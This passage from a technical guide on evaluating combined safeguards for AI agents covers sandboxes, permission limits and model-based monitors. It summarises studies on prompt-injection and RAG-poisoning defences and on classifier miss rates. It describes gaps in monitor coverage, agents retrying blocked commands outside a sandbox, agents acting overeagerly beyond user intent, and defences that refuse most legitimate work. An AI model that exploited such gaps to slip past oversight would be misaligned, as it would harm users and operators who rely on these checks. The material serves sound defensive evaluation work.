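| 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80% | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 40% | 30% | 9% |

All three mixes give identical results in the first three configurations, but attack success with both safeguards is 21% in one mix and 9% in another. Evaluators who assumed the safeguards were independent would report 15% for every mix. The rate is 21% when most removable attacks are visible, because the safeguards stop many of the same attacks and both miss those that are task-bound and hidden. It is 9% when most removable attacks are hidden, because each safeguard stops many of the attacks the other misses.

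Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they ran several versions of a program side by side in the hope that at least one would give the right answer. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, start from Eckhardt and Lee's result that separately developed versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* attributes this to some inputs being harder than others. Versions tend to fail on the same hard inputs, and the more the difficulty varies, the further the failures depart from independence. Littlewood and Miller show that using different development methods makes joint failures less likely. In theory, the versions could even fail together less often than independent ones would.

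The same reasoning applies to attacks. Take only the attacks that would succeed without safeguards, and suppose that each has some chance of getting past the restriction and some chance of getting past the monitor. The share that gets past both is:

(average chance of passing restriction) × (average chance of passing monitoring) + (covariance of the two chances)

The covariance is positive if attacks that tend to pass one safeguard also tend to pass the other. In the mix where the two safeguards together let 21% through, the covariance is 0.075. This raises the share of attacks that pass both from the independent prediction of 0.1875 to 0.2625, which gives 21% when multiplied by the 80% baseline. In the 9% mix, the covariance is −0.075. The formula leaves out any effect that a safeguard has on the agent's behaviour. An agent that finds the network closed may try several other routes, which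 gives the monitor more chances to catch it, or it may switch to a quieter attack.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) apply these models to computer security in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*. They consider claims of independent failure hard to justify and rarely, if ever, correct. They prefer "tailored diversity" where designers know enough to use it. Each layer is then strongest against the threats most likely to get through the others. For the server repair, that would mean tuning the monitor to recognise damage to the configuration directory, since the firewall already stops traffic to unapproved addresses. Such a monitor might do worse when tested alone than one tuned to catch data theft, but it would add more safety when used with the firewall. A blue team that chose monitors by testing each one alone could therefore pick the wrong one.

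### Poisoned building regulations

Outside research on control protocols, no published experiment seems to test every combination of permission limits and a model-based monitor on shell tasks. Two factorial experiments on related problems are similar enough to show how the calculations work with real data.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tests a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. The system looks up relevant passages in a library of official documents and related facts in a graph extracted from them, and a language model uses these to write the answer. In the test, an attacker who could add documents to the library planted false claims about when particular rules apply.

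The system had three defences, which He tested in all eight combinations on 72 poisoned questions, three times each. A retrieval filter gave a lower rank to passages from documents missing from an official list. A graph check removed facts that contradicted a set of known values. A generation check used a small language model to compare each sentence of the answer with the evidence it cited, and withheld the answer unless the evidence supported it. The retrieval filter resembles a permission restriction because it limits what reaches the model, while the generation check resembles a monitor. The table leaves out the graph check, whose effect on correct answers was smaller than the variation between repeats.

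| Configuration | Attack success | Poisoned questions answered correctly | Poisoned questions refused | Clean questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15.7% | 42.1% | 0% | 89.7% |
| Retrieval filter only | 2.3% | 85.6% | 0% | 92.3% |
| Generation check only | 4.6% | 4.6% | 72.2% | 15.4% |
| Both | 0% | 19.4% | 76.9% | 32.1% |

He measures each safeguard's contribution by the accuracy it adds on poisoned questions, counting refusals as wrong. The retrieval filter raises accuracy by 0.435 alone but by only 0.148 when added to the generation check, an interaction of −0.287. Evaluators shouldn't quote these accuracy gains as falls in attack success. The filter lowers attack success by 13.4 points alone and by 4.6 when added last.

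The choice of measure matters even more for the generation check. For these four configurations, its Shapley share of the 15.7-point fall in attack success is 6.7 points, but its share of the change in correct answers is −51.9 points. The check stopped attacks mainly by refusing to answer, and it refused most clean questions too. In the main batch of runs, every refusal came from a sentence it couldn't confirm, and it never found a contradiction between an answer and its evidence. If an evaluation reported only attack success, the check would get about two-fifths of the credit even though the check made the system nearly useless.

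The ratio scale adds little here because the counts are so small. If the two defences worked independently, we would expect one or two of the 216 poisoned answers to succeed with both on, and none did. The five attacks that succeeded with only the retrieval filter on are more informative, because none of those answers cited a planted passage. In two similar cases examined from a later batch, the false claim was in the descriptions attached to the graph, which none of the three defences inspected. Of the four classes, this failure belongs to the one where evaluators miss a route when they list how the harm could happen.

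He concludes that the layers interacted too strongly to isolate each one's contribution. That is right if "contribution" means one number that holds in every setting. The retrieval filter's gain in correct answers ranges from 0.097 to 0.435 depending on which other defences are on, and a Shapley value would hide that range. But the filter helped and the generation check hurt in every setting, which is enough to choose between them.

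### Eight configurations of PACE

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, ran a larger factorial experiment on a defence against prompt injection. PACE checks each tool call just before it runs, and the experiment switched three parts of it on and off:

- *Path confinement* tracks where data came from. It intervenes if secrets or untrusted text could flow into a call with an unsafe effect.
- *Effect verification* turns the user's request into a set of permitted effects, with limits on matters such as the resource, the arguments and the budget. It then applies nine checks to each call.
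- *Boundary adaptation* adjusts how the system handles a call at the point of execution, mainly so that it doesn't refuse indiscriminately.

All three apply fixed rules and don't use a generative model to make decisions. Effect verification is close to a permission restriction written for each request, and path confinement is a rule-based monitor. The experiment therefore can't show how well a model-based monitor would perform, or how one would interact with a sandbox.

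Li and colleagues ran all eight configurations on the same 1,167 cases from eight benchmarks, using one model, Qwen-3.8-27B. Attack success on five of the benchmarks was:

| Parts switched on | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | PASB | MCPTox | MSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 25.0% | 41.4% | 5.2% | 24.8% |
| Path | 0% | 0% | 31.0% | 0.8% | 7.1% |
| Effect | 0% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Boundary | 33.3% | 23.3% | 41.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
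| Path and effect | 0% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% | 5.8% |
| Path and boundary | 0% | 0% | 39.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Effect and boundary | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All three | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On two other benchmarks, ASB and the harder version of InjecAgent, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so those cases couldn't show how much each part of the defence contributed. The remaining benchmark, WASP, had only 12 cases for each type of attack.

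The AgentDojo results show why it isn't enough to test the full system and versions with one part removed. Path confinement alone reduced attack success from 37.4% to zero, and so did effect verification alone. Each therefore contributes 37.4 percentage points when added first and nothing when added last. If Li and colleagues had only removed one part at a time from the full system, every version would have scored zero and none of the parts would have seemed to matter.

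Path confinement and effect verification differed much more in how far they reduced the agent's usefulness. The next table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed on three benchmarks and the share of MCPTox cases that ended in refusal (lower is better).

| Parts switched on | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDyn tasks | PASB tasks | MCPTox refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 66.7% | 100% | 42.2% |
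| Path | 13.6% | 0% | 0% | 78.4% |
| Effect | 64.6% | 36.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Boundary | 76.8% | 66.7% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Path and effect | 65.2% | 36.7% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Path and boundary | 13.6% | 0% | 0% | 46.5% |
| Effect and boundary | 66.2% | 31.7% | 100% | 1.6% |
| All three | 67.2% | 33.3% | 100% | 2.3% |

Path confinement alone stopped every AgentDyn attack, but the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks. Effect verification stopped nearly as many attacks and preserved more than half of the agent's baseline usefulness. On MCPTox, effect verification refused almost everything. Adding boundary adaptation reduced refusals to 1.6% without letting any attack through.

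Li and colleagues credit effect verification with most of the security. Shapley values calculated from their published rates support that claim clearly on PASB and more narrowly on MCPTox, but not on the other three benchmarks. The table gives each part's share of the fall in attack success, in points rounded to one decimal place.

| Benchmark | Total fall | Path | Effect | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
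| AgentDojo | 37.4 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 1.4 |
| AgentDyn | 25.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.4 |
| PASB | 41.4 | 3.8 | 39.1 | −1.5 |
| MCPTox | 5.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 | −0.1 |
| MSB | 24.8 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 12.1 |

Path confinement gets as much credit as effect verification on AgentDojo and slightly more on AgentDyn, while boundary adaptation gets the most on MSB. Effect verification compares better when usefulness is also considered, because path confinement keeps attack success low partly by blocking nearly everything. Effect verification with boundary adaptation matched the full system's attack success on all five benchmarks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a security benefit unique to the full combination.

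These shares are harder to interpret because the switch for effect verification also turns on a component that can restore a call blocked by path confinement if the call passes the effect checks. On AgentDyn, path confinement proposed an intervention in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls, and the agent regained its usefulness because the system overrode those blocks. Path confinement therefore adds little to effect verification partly because PACE lets effect verification overrule it. A system that required both safeguards to approve every call would probably give different results.

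The figures come from one run with fixed settings, and Li and colleagues do not claim that the differences are statistically significant. Usefulness also varied with the choice of tasks. Compared with no defence, the full system lost at most three points of usefulness on the complete benchmarks, but it lost half its usefulness on the AgentDyn cases in this experiment.

### When one safeguard weakens another

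Safeguards can also interfere with each other. For example, customers' endpoint-detection software can't inspect the contents of the virtual machine around Claude Cowork, which looks like a single opaque process from outside. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

In the worked example, suppose the restriction is a virtual machine and the monitor runs outside it, where it receives none of the agent's commands once the machine is on. With both safeguards on, the monitor would stop nothing, and attack success would be 40%, the same as with restriction alone. The restriction's contribution when added last would be 30 − 40 = −10 points. An operator who already had the monitor would make the system less safe by adding the virtual machine, even though the virtual machine alone lowers attack success by 40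 points. The restriction's Shapley share would still be positive, at 15 points.

A strongly negative interaction could mean that two safeguards stop the same attacks or that one has disabled the other. The counts for task-bound attacks help distinguish these explanations, because the restriction has no direct effect on such attacks. In the original example, 30 task-bound attacks succeed with the monitor on, whether or not the restriction is on. If the virtual machine blinds the monitor, that number rises to 80. Evaluators who find such a rise should compare the records the monitor received with and without the restriction. If the commands are missing when the restriction is on, moving the monitor inside the boundary or sending it a live copy of the commands may restore the lost protection.

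## Check that each safeguard is really on or really off

A full factorial design gives misleading numbers if the restriction doesn't work in the configurations labelled "restriction on", or if switching off the monitor also changes something else. Before the main runs, evaluators therefore need to check that the restriction works in the environment where the agent runs, and that "monitor off" differs from "monitor on" only in the monitor's verdicts.

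### Testing a restriction from the agent's position

In several laboratory incidents in 2026, staff wrongly believed that test environments were closed off from the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

A restriction can be turned on in the settings and still do nothing. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands. If a missing software package prevents the sandbox from starting, Claude Code shows a warning and, by default, runs the commands without the sandbox. Administrators can configure Claude Code to refuse to start instead. Even when the sandbox is running, its default rules let commands read credential files. In the server repair, an evaluator could record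 "sandbox on" while the agent could still read the database password.

The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's built-in file and web tools run outside it and follow separate permission rules, so the agent may still be able to read a file that the shell can't. Anthropic tells users to check the sandbox by asking Claude to run the test commands, because commands that users type themselves usually run outside it.

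Evaluators should do the same with every tool the agent has. For the server repair, they could have the agent try to reach an unapproved address from the shell, from a Python script and from its web tool. All three attempts should fail. The agent should then try to connect to the address that supplies packages. If that fails too, the network may be broken, which would also explain the first three failures. Finally, the evaluators should lift the restriction and repeat the three attempts. If they still fail, the test was faulty and can't show whether the restriction works.

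*Permission Denied* (2026) describes Boundary-Bench, a framework that adds enforced limits to existing tests of coding agents. Network traffic goes through a proxy that the agent can't reconfigure, files outside a small workspace are read-only, and the agent runs as a user who can't regain higher privileges. Every process the agent starts inherits these limits, but set-up and scoring run outside them. The agent gets no notice of the limits and encounters them only as ordinary errors.

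Keeping the agent's instructions the same matters because a warning alone can change its behaviour. In Han's experiment, the models refused 69% of attacks in an agent program that labelled incoming tasks as coming from an untrusted sender, compared with 35% and 46% in the two programs that gave no such warning. If the "sandbox on" configuration also added a sentence about the sandbox to the agent's instructions, attack success could fall even if the sandbox were broken.

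Some evaluators require these checks before testing begins. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) tests software that applies written policies to an agent's tool calls. Its benchmark starts only after a "conformance gate" confirms, among other things, that a policy which matches a call really changes what passes between agent and tool. A good benchmark score can't make up for failing this gate.

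Evaluators also need to know which layer refused an action. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) examines a guard that judges each proposed call and a sandbox that blocks forbidden access while a tool runs. In some configurations, the program around the agent checks calls before they start, so a call whose refusal is recorded under "sandbox" may never have reached the sandbox. To test the sandbox itself, the study includes attempts to write through an alias, which get past those earlier checks. Evaluators need to test each restriction with at least a few attacks that only that restriction can stop.

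### Eight versions of one system

Qishuai Jing's *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, a single-author preprint, reports both a predicted and a measured result for the same sandbox. Jing's system sits between an agent and the operating system. A rule-based gate allows each proposed action, refuses it or asks for approval, and a separate program carries out the approved actions. Jing tested eight variants of the system, which add safeguards in steps, on a benchmark of 313 cases.

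The main attack figures come from 117 commands that disguise a forbidden action, for example by using an abbreviated file path or deleting a file through Python. Jing left out five others that the Windows command shell could not run under any variant. The table shows five of the eight variants.

| Variant | Successful attacks out of 117 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 | 98.3% |
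| Rules applied to the command text | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full set of rules, approvals and records | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same, plus a check that an approved file hasn't changed | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same, plus an operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

Jing draws causal conclusions only from the last two steps, because each adds a single mechanism. The earlier steps change several things at once, and some variants don't accept the same kinds of input.

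The file check appears to have no effect in this table because it is meant to stop a different attack, in which the agent alters a file after getting approval to run it. In a separate group of 31 cases involving tampering and misused approvals, the check raised the share of cases blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Even a clean comparison can miss a safeguard's contribution if it doesn't include the attacks the safeguard is meant to stop.

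The sandbox lowered attack success by 23 points when added after the other safeguards. Jing had no variant with the sandbox alone, so its effect on an otherwise unprotected system is unknown. The figures also count every request for approval as approved, because an agent might grant its own requests. If a person refused some of them, the sandbox would have fewer attacks to stop.

Another problem is that the 7.7% is a prediction. Jing used a set of rules, called a behavioural model, to predict how the sandbox would handle the full benchmark, rather than running the cases in it. The model first predicted that the system would wrongly deny 11 of 54 harmless tasks. Jing reviewed these cases and found that five were read-only operations that the model had treated as writes. The other six, or 11.1% of the harmless tasks, were real denials. The gate would have allowed all 54, but the sandbox permitted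 writing in fewer places.

### What happened when the commands ran

Jing then ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox, using a relocated copy of the system. Of the 66 that Jing considers a fair test, the tool or shell layer refused 57, the approval layer refused 4, and 5 took effect. The other 28, such as those the agent declined or that could not run, are not evidence for the sandbox. Neither are the 4 approval refusals, which came from the approval rule. Each of the 57 tool or shell refusals counts only if the command would have run without the sandbox, because Windows has its own access controls that might have stopped it anyway. Jing warns that counting both kinds of refusal together overstates what the sandbox contributes.

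To measure the sandbox's effect directly, Jing ran the commands again with the protection removed, leaving out six that could still have reached the live system. Of the remaining 88 commands, 45 changed from refused to executed, and none changed the other way. Jing calls this share, 51.1%, the marginal interception rate.

The tool, shell and approval layers had refused 61 commands, well over 45. Even if all six excluded commands were among these, at least ten of the refused commands still did not run when the protection was removed. An evaluator who credited the sandbox with blocking all 61 would therefore overstate its effect.

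The comparison also isn't quite as clean as Jing suggests. The "on" setting limited where the agent could write and refused any request for wider access, while the "off" setting gave the agent full access and removed approvals. The 45 commands therefore reflect the combined effect of the sandbox and the approval rule. A full factorial design would have separated the two effects.

Of the five commands that took effect, only one, a deletion on another disk volume, clearly escaped the sandbox. Three others deleted files inside the workspace, where the sandbox allows writing, so they were harmful but didn't break the restriction. Jing considers the remaining result contaminated because the agent had created scratch files during the run. Counting all five gives the 7.6% rate, which is closer to the harm that remains, while counting only the clear escape gives 1.5%, which is closer to how often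 the boundary failed.

The measured 7.6% and the predicted 7.7% come from different sets of commands, so their closeness does not confirm the behavioural model. On the 66 commands used for the measured rate, the model predicted 3.0%. Across all 94 commands, it predicted that five would take effect, and five did, but none of them were the ones it had predicted.

The model and the real runs agreed on 84 of the 94 commands (89.4%), but predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 89. Harm was so rare that the score mostly reflected agreement on harmless outcomes. Evaluators who simulate a restriction should compare the simulation with real runs case by case, starting with the cases where either one shows harm.

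One mistake in the model was the assumption that a sandbox that blocks writes to a location also blocks deletions there. The escape on the other disk volume shows that this can be false, since the real sandbox blocks writes there but allows deletions. An evaluator who tested only writes would have missed this gap.

Faults in the test equipment can look like safety too. In Jing's early runs, some commands never reached the agent, one prepared script never ran, and a missing environment variable produced a "path not found" error. The scoring software also counted ordinary words in the output as denials. A bug in the system itself made two kinds of request fail every time, which looked like stricter security. A refusal should count only if the log shows which layer caused it and the same attack works with that layer off.

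Logs need protection from the agent as well. Han recorded the traffic between the agent program and the language model at a gateway, where neither the agent nor the attacker could rewrite it. A gateway log doesn't include actions the agent program takes without calling the model, so evaluators should also inspect the machine after each run.

### Removing a monitor without changing the rest

Switching off a monitor can weaken a restriction without anyone noticing. When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. In automatic mode, a classifier reviews the retry. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the retry normally runs without review, according to Anthropic's documentation. An evaluator who changed modes to remove the classifier would also let Claude get around the sandbox, and the resulting rise in successful attacks would make the classifier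 look more valuable than it is. Disabling unsandboxed retries in both modes would avoid this.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, distinguish four operations that researchers often report under the same name, *ablation*:

- *Deletion* switches a component off. Whatever the system does without the component then decides the fate of its inputs.
- *Constant substitution* keeps the component running but replaces all its verdicts with one answer, such as "harmless".
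- *Repair* corrects a fault in the component and leaves everything else alone.
- *Transplant* puts a different, independently tested component in its place.

They compared these operations on BARBICAN, their own research group's gateway, which screens inputs for prompt injection before a language model's tool calls go through. The test set had 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks. BARBICAN's earlier stages handled most prompts and sent 7,453 uncertain ones to a small classifier, the *arbitrator*. The gateway blocked any prompt the arbitrator classified as harmful. It released a prompt classified as harmless only if the prompt met further conditions, and otherwise blocked it as a precaution.

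| Operation on the arbitrator | Decisions changed out of 25,000 |
|---|---|
| Deletion: its inputs count as allowed, subject to later checks | 674 |
| Deletion: its inputs stay unresolved | 135 |
| Deletion: the gateway's own fallback treats them as harmful | 12 |
| Substitution: every verdict is "harmful" | 12 |
| Substitution: every verdict is "harmless" | 140 |
| Repair of a fault in how it read text | 55 |
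| Transplant of a stronger classifier | 16 |

Estimates of the same arbitrator's effect, made by deleting it, range from 12 to 674 decisions. In the version that gives 674, the prompts no longer counted as unresolved, so the precautionary block didn't apply to them. A later check still blocked 6,767 of the 7,453 prompts, and the gateway released the other 686, compared with 12 when the arbitrator was on. The difference of 674 mostly measures the loss of the precautionary block rather than the quality of the arbitrator's judgement.

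Constant substitution leaves the precautionary block and the release conditions in place. With every verdict set to "harmful", the gateway blocked the 12 prompts it had previously released. All 12 were attacks, so this was a small improvement on the real arbitrator. With every verdict set to "harmless", the gateway released those 12 prompts and 140 more, all of them attacks. The verdicts could have changed at most these 152 decisions, or about 0.6% of the total.

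Deleting a monitor is still the right experiment if an operator plans to remove it for good, because the result includes the effect on any rules that depend on it. But the operator has to say what will happen to the inputs the monitor used to review. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş looked at 19 layered defences against prompt injection, 16 of which had been tested by removing or isolating components to measure their contributions. Only one evaluation fully stated what happened to a deleted stage's inputs, and none replaced a stage's verdict with a constant one.

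### The most a monitor's verdicts can change

The limit of 152 follows from how BARBICAN routes its inputs. A monitor can't affect inputs it never receives. Among those it does receive, its verdict makes no difference if the system would block the input either way. This leaves the inputs that the monitor receives and that a "harmless" verdict would release. Call this the *releasable set*. Then:

(decisions that any change of verdicts can alter) ≤ (size of the releasable set)

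(gain in correct decisions over always answering "harmful") ≤ (harmless inputs in the releasable set)

The second line holds because a monitor that always answers "harmful" blocks the whole set. A monitor can do better than that only by letting something harmless through, and each attack it lets through makes the result worse.

In BARBICAN, 96.8% of the prompts sent to the arbitrator were attacks, and the other 237 were harmless. The release conditions didn't let any of the harmless prompts through, so even a perfect arbitrator could not have corrected those decisions. The second limit was therefore zero, and the arbitrator could not have done better than a fixed answer of "harmful".

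A wrong setting had garbled the arbitrator's input text. Correcting it turned a classifier that did worse than chance into a useful one, but the gateway then caught slightly fewer attacks, 10,043 instead of 10,084. The repaired arbitrator labeled prompts harmless about twice as often, and because nearly all its inputs were attacks, 93% of those labels were wrong. Most of these prompts stayed blocked, but the number of attacks released rose from 12 to 53.

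In the transplant test, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş replaced the arbitrator with Prompt Guard 2, a separate injection detector that was much better at telling harmless prompts from attacks. Only 16 decisions changed. The detector correctly recognised 202 harmless prompts, but the gateway released none of them. When they put the same detector in an earlier stage that helps route prompts, 1,015 decisions changed, and the gateway caught more attacks and blocked fewer harmless prompts. Improving the arbitrator was the wrong choice for this gateway, and a deletion test alone would not have shown that.

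The four operations don't always give such different results. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also simulated a gateway made from publicly available classifiers. About half the prompts that reached its arbitrator were attacks, and the releasable set contained 1,231 harmless prompts. Deletion and substitution had effects of similar size, and the arbitrator made 519 more correct decisions than the better of the two constant answers. Deletion is most misleading when earlier stages send a monitor almost nothing but attacks, or when strict rules override most of its "harmless" verdicts.

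A change elsewhere in a system can also make a monitor ineffective. In earlier versions of BARBICAN, another component stored a list of patterns that included entries from the test set, and the arbitrator's releasable set contained 3,309 harmless prompts. After the developers cleaned the list, the releasable set contained no harmless prompts. The arbitrator kept running and recording verdicts but could no longer improve the result. Evaluators should therefore repeat the constant substitutions whenever any part of the system changes.

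An ordinary check for worse overall results can miss this problem. In the simulation, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş introduced a fault that stopped every "harmless" verdict from releasing anything. A test based on constant substitution detected the fault in all 42 settings they had held back for the comparison. A check for significantly worse decisions found it in 20, and a check on the arbitrator's accuracy found it in none, because the arbitrator hadn't changed. Checking accuracy worked better for faults in the arbitrator, so the tests complement each other.

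### Using the bound with an agent in a shell

BARBICAN judged separate prompts, and the limit assumes that a decision about one input doesn't affect how the system handles the next. This doesn't hold for an agent, because if the monitor blocks a command, the agent may try something else, and the rest of the run will differ. The limit therefore applies directly only up to the first decision that changes. Evaluators have to run the agent again to find out what happens after that.

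The calculation is still useful for recorded actions. In the Codex snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewing agent denied 7 of the 720 actions it saw. Fixing every verdict at "approve" would change 7 decisions, and fixing every verdict at "deny" would change 713. No reviewer that saw only those actions could change more than 720 decisions. A better reviewer wouldn't stop harm done inside the sandbox unless the operator also sent it some of the actions taken there.

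A monitor that changes only one decision can still prevent the whole harm if the attack depends on that decision. Stealing the database password, for example, takes one command. Evaluators should therefore use the limit to check whether a monitor can affect the outcome at all, and use attack success to measure how much it does. They should also check whether the decisions the monitor can change include the steps each attack needs.

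For the "monitor off" configurations, it is usually cleanest to keep the monitor running and replace each verdict with "allow" before any other part of the system reads it. This leaves the delays, the routing and the restriction unchanged. Evaluators should also withhold any comments from the monitor that the agent could see, because an agent that reads a warning may change course without being blocked.

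Another useful comparison is with a monitor that blocks at random, at the same rate as the real one. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş used random verdicts in their simulation to check whether the arbitrator did better than chance. In a shell test, random blocking could lower attack success because it interrupts long attacks and sometimes stops the crucial command. If the real monitor does no better, its protection comes from how often it interrupts the agent rather than from recognising harm.

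## Measure what monitoring and resampling add

An active monitor may still add little safety if harmful actions never reach it, if it misclassifies them as harmless, or if the agent succeeds another way after being blocked. Evaluators need to measure how often each of these happens, because each has a different remedy.

### Coverage, misses and what follows a flag

*Coverage* is the share of actions that a monitor checks. Few operators send every action to a second model, because each check takes time and costs money. OpenAI's reviewing agent for Codex checks only requests to leave the sandbox, such as requests to use a blocked network connection, make an edit outside the permitted folders or visit a new website.

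The coverage that counts for safety is the share of harmful actions checked, which can differ from the share of all actions. The *end-to-end miss rate*, which includes harmful actions the monitor never saw, is:

(share of harmful actions not checked) + (share checked) × (miss rate on checked actions)

If a monitor checks 80% of harmful actions and misses 10% of those, 28% get through. A perfect monitor with the same coverage would still let 20% through, so the operator should extend coverage before buying a better model.

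After a flag, the system can end the run, return a refusal to the agent, or ask a person. The choice can matter more than the miss rate. Suppose a monitor checks everything, misses 17% of harmful actions, and makes each error independently:

| What the attack needs | What follows a flag | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful action | The run ends | 17% |
| One harmful action | The agent may try again, up to three tries in all | 43% |
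| Three harmful actions | The run ends | 0.5% |

In practice, a monitor that misclassifies a request once will probably misclassify it again, which would lower the 43% and raise the 0.5%. Evaluators should therefore measure attack success on whole runs and use the action-level rates to explain it.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives the most detailed public figures for a monitor in everyday use. Fixed rules first approve file reads, searches, edits inside the project folder, and anything the user has specifically allowed. A classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks everything else, including most shell commands.

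The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also strips out the tool outputs, because they may carry planted instructions. The first stage gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same input again and reasons before it decides.

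| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage receives only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can release some of them but can't catch anything the first stage missed. Adding it can therefore only lower the false positive rate and raise the miss rate, and evaluators need to know how well it separates harmless actions from harmful ones. Anthropic's rates imply that it releases about 95% of the harmless actions it receives, 11% of the overeager ones and 4% of the data thefts.

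In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the dangerous action but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, when a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), the classifier treats this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change made the classifier worse overall.

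The 17% is a rough figure because it corresponds to 9 of 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. The cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, which may make the results look somewhat better than they would on new cases.

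The classifier's results also depend on its input. When Anthropic added the agent's explanations and the tool outputs, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it had the lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had clearly requested. An evaluation report should therefore state both the monitor's model and its input.

Evaluators who test Claude Code also have to check which mode each session is in. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, but sessions run from a script still started in manual mode.

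### From actions to runs

False alarms add up over a run, just as an attacker's chances do. If a monitor blocks a share *f* of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of *n* checked actions is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

At 0.4% per action, a run of 100 checked actions has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. At the first stage's 8.5%, a false alarm is practically certain, and the average run would have eight or nine.

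When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system hands control to a person, or ends the process if there is no one to ask. With the first stage alone, mistaken blocks on harmless work would reach the limit of 20 after about 235 checked actions on average, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. Adding the second stage therefore allows much longer unattended runs, but it also causes the system to miss more harmful actions.

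*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both action and task rates, so readers can check the assumption of independence. The paper runs several monitors on SABER, a benchmark of software tasks in which carrying out a legitimate request naively causes a specific harm. The fourth column below gives the formula's results for the paper's action rates and average numbers of approval calls.

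| Monitor | Commands blocked | Approval calls per task | Tasks with a block, if independent | Tasks with a block, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 10.1% | 6.2 | 48% | 48.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 4.6% | 10.5 | 39% | 36.6% |
| CARE | 11.6% | 10.1 | 71% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 10.0% | 9.9 | 65% | 36.7% |
| TS-Guard | 22.8% | 8.2 | 88% | 65.7% |

These rates count all blocks, including correct ones. The formula works well for auto mode and badly for Qwen3Guard, although the two block about the same share of commands. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with a substitute model as its classifier. Some of the gap comes from differences in task length. The rest probably comes from blocks that cluster in the same task, for instance when an agent rewords a blocked command and tries again. The formula is good enough for planning a test, but evaluators should count the runs with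 a false alarm directly.

### When harmful actions are rare

When intrusions are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false positive rate is low. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, of which about 20 belong to intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Missing some intrusions makes much less difference. A detector that catches only 70% of them, with the lower false alarm rate, still has 58% real alarms.

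The calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem. If *b* is the share of checked actions that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the monitor flags, and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is:

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The next table puts Anthropic's rates for overeager actions into this formula. The frequencies of harmful actions are invented.

| Harmful actions among those checked | Blocks that are right, first stage alone | Blocks that are right, both stages |
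|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions would make either version look excellent. In deployment, harmful actions are presumably rare, so most of either version's blocks would be mistakes. Evaluators should therefore report the miss rate and the false positive rate, which don't depend on the proportion of harmful actions. Operators can then use their own estimate of that proportion to calculate what share of flags would be correct.

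How much this share matters depends on what happens after a flag. In auto mode, the agent usually just has to retry once after a false block, so an operator can tolerate many of them. If every flag goes to a person, a share of 17% means that five in six alerts that person reviews are false. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, but he cites studies of power stations and factories, which suggest that most operators would lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings were false.

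### An independent test with ambiguous requests

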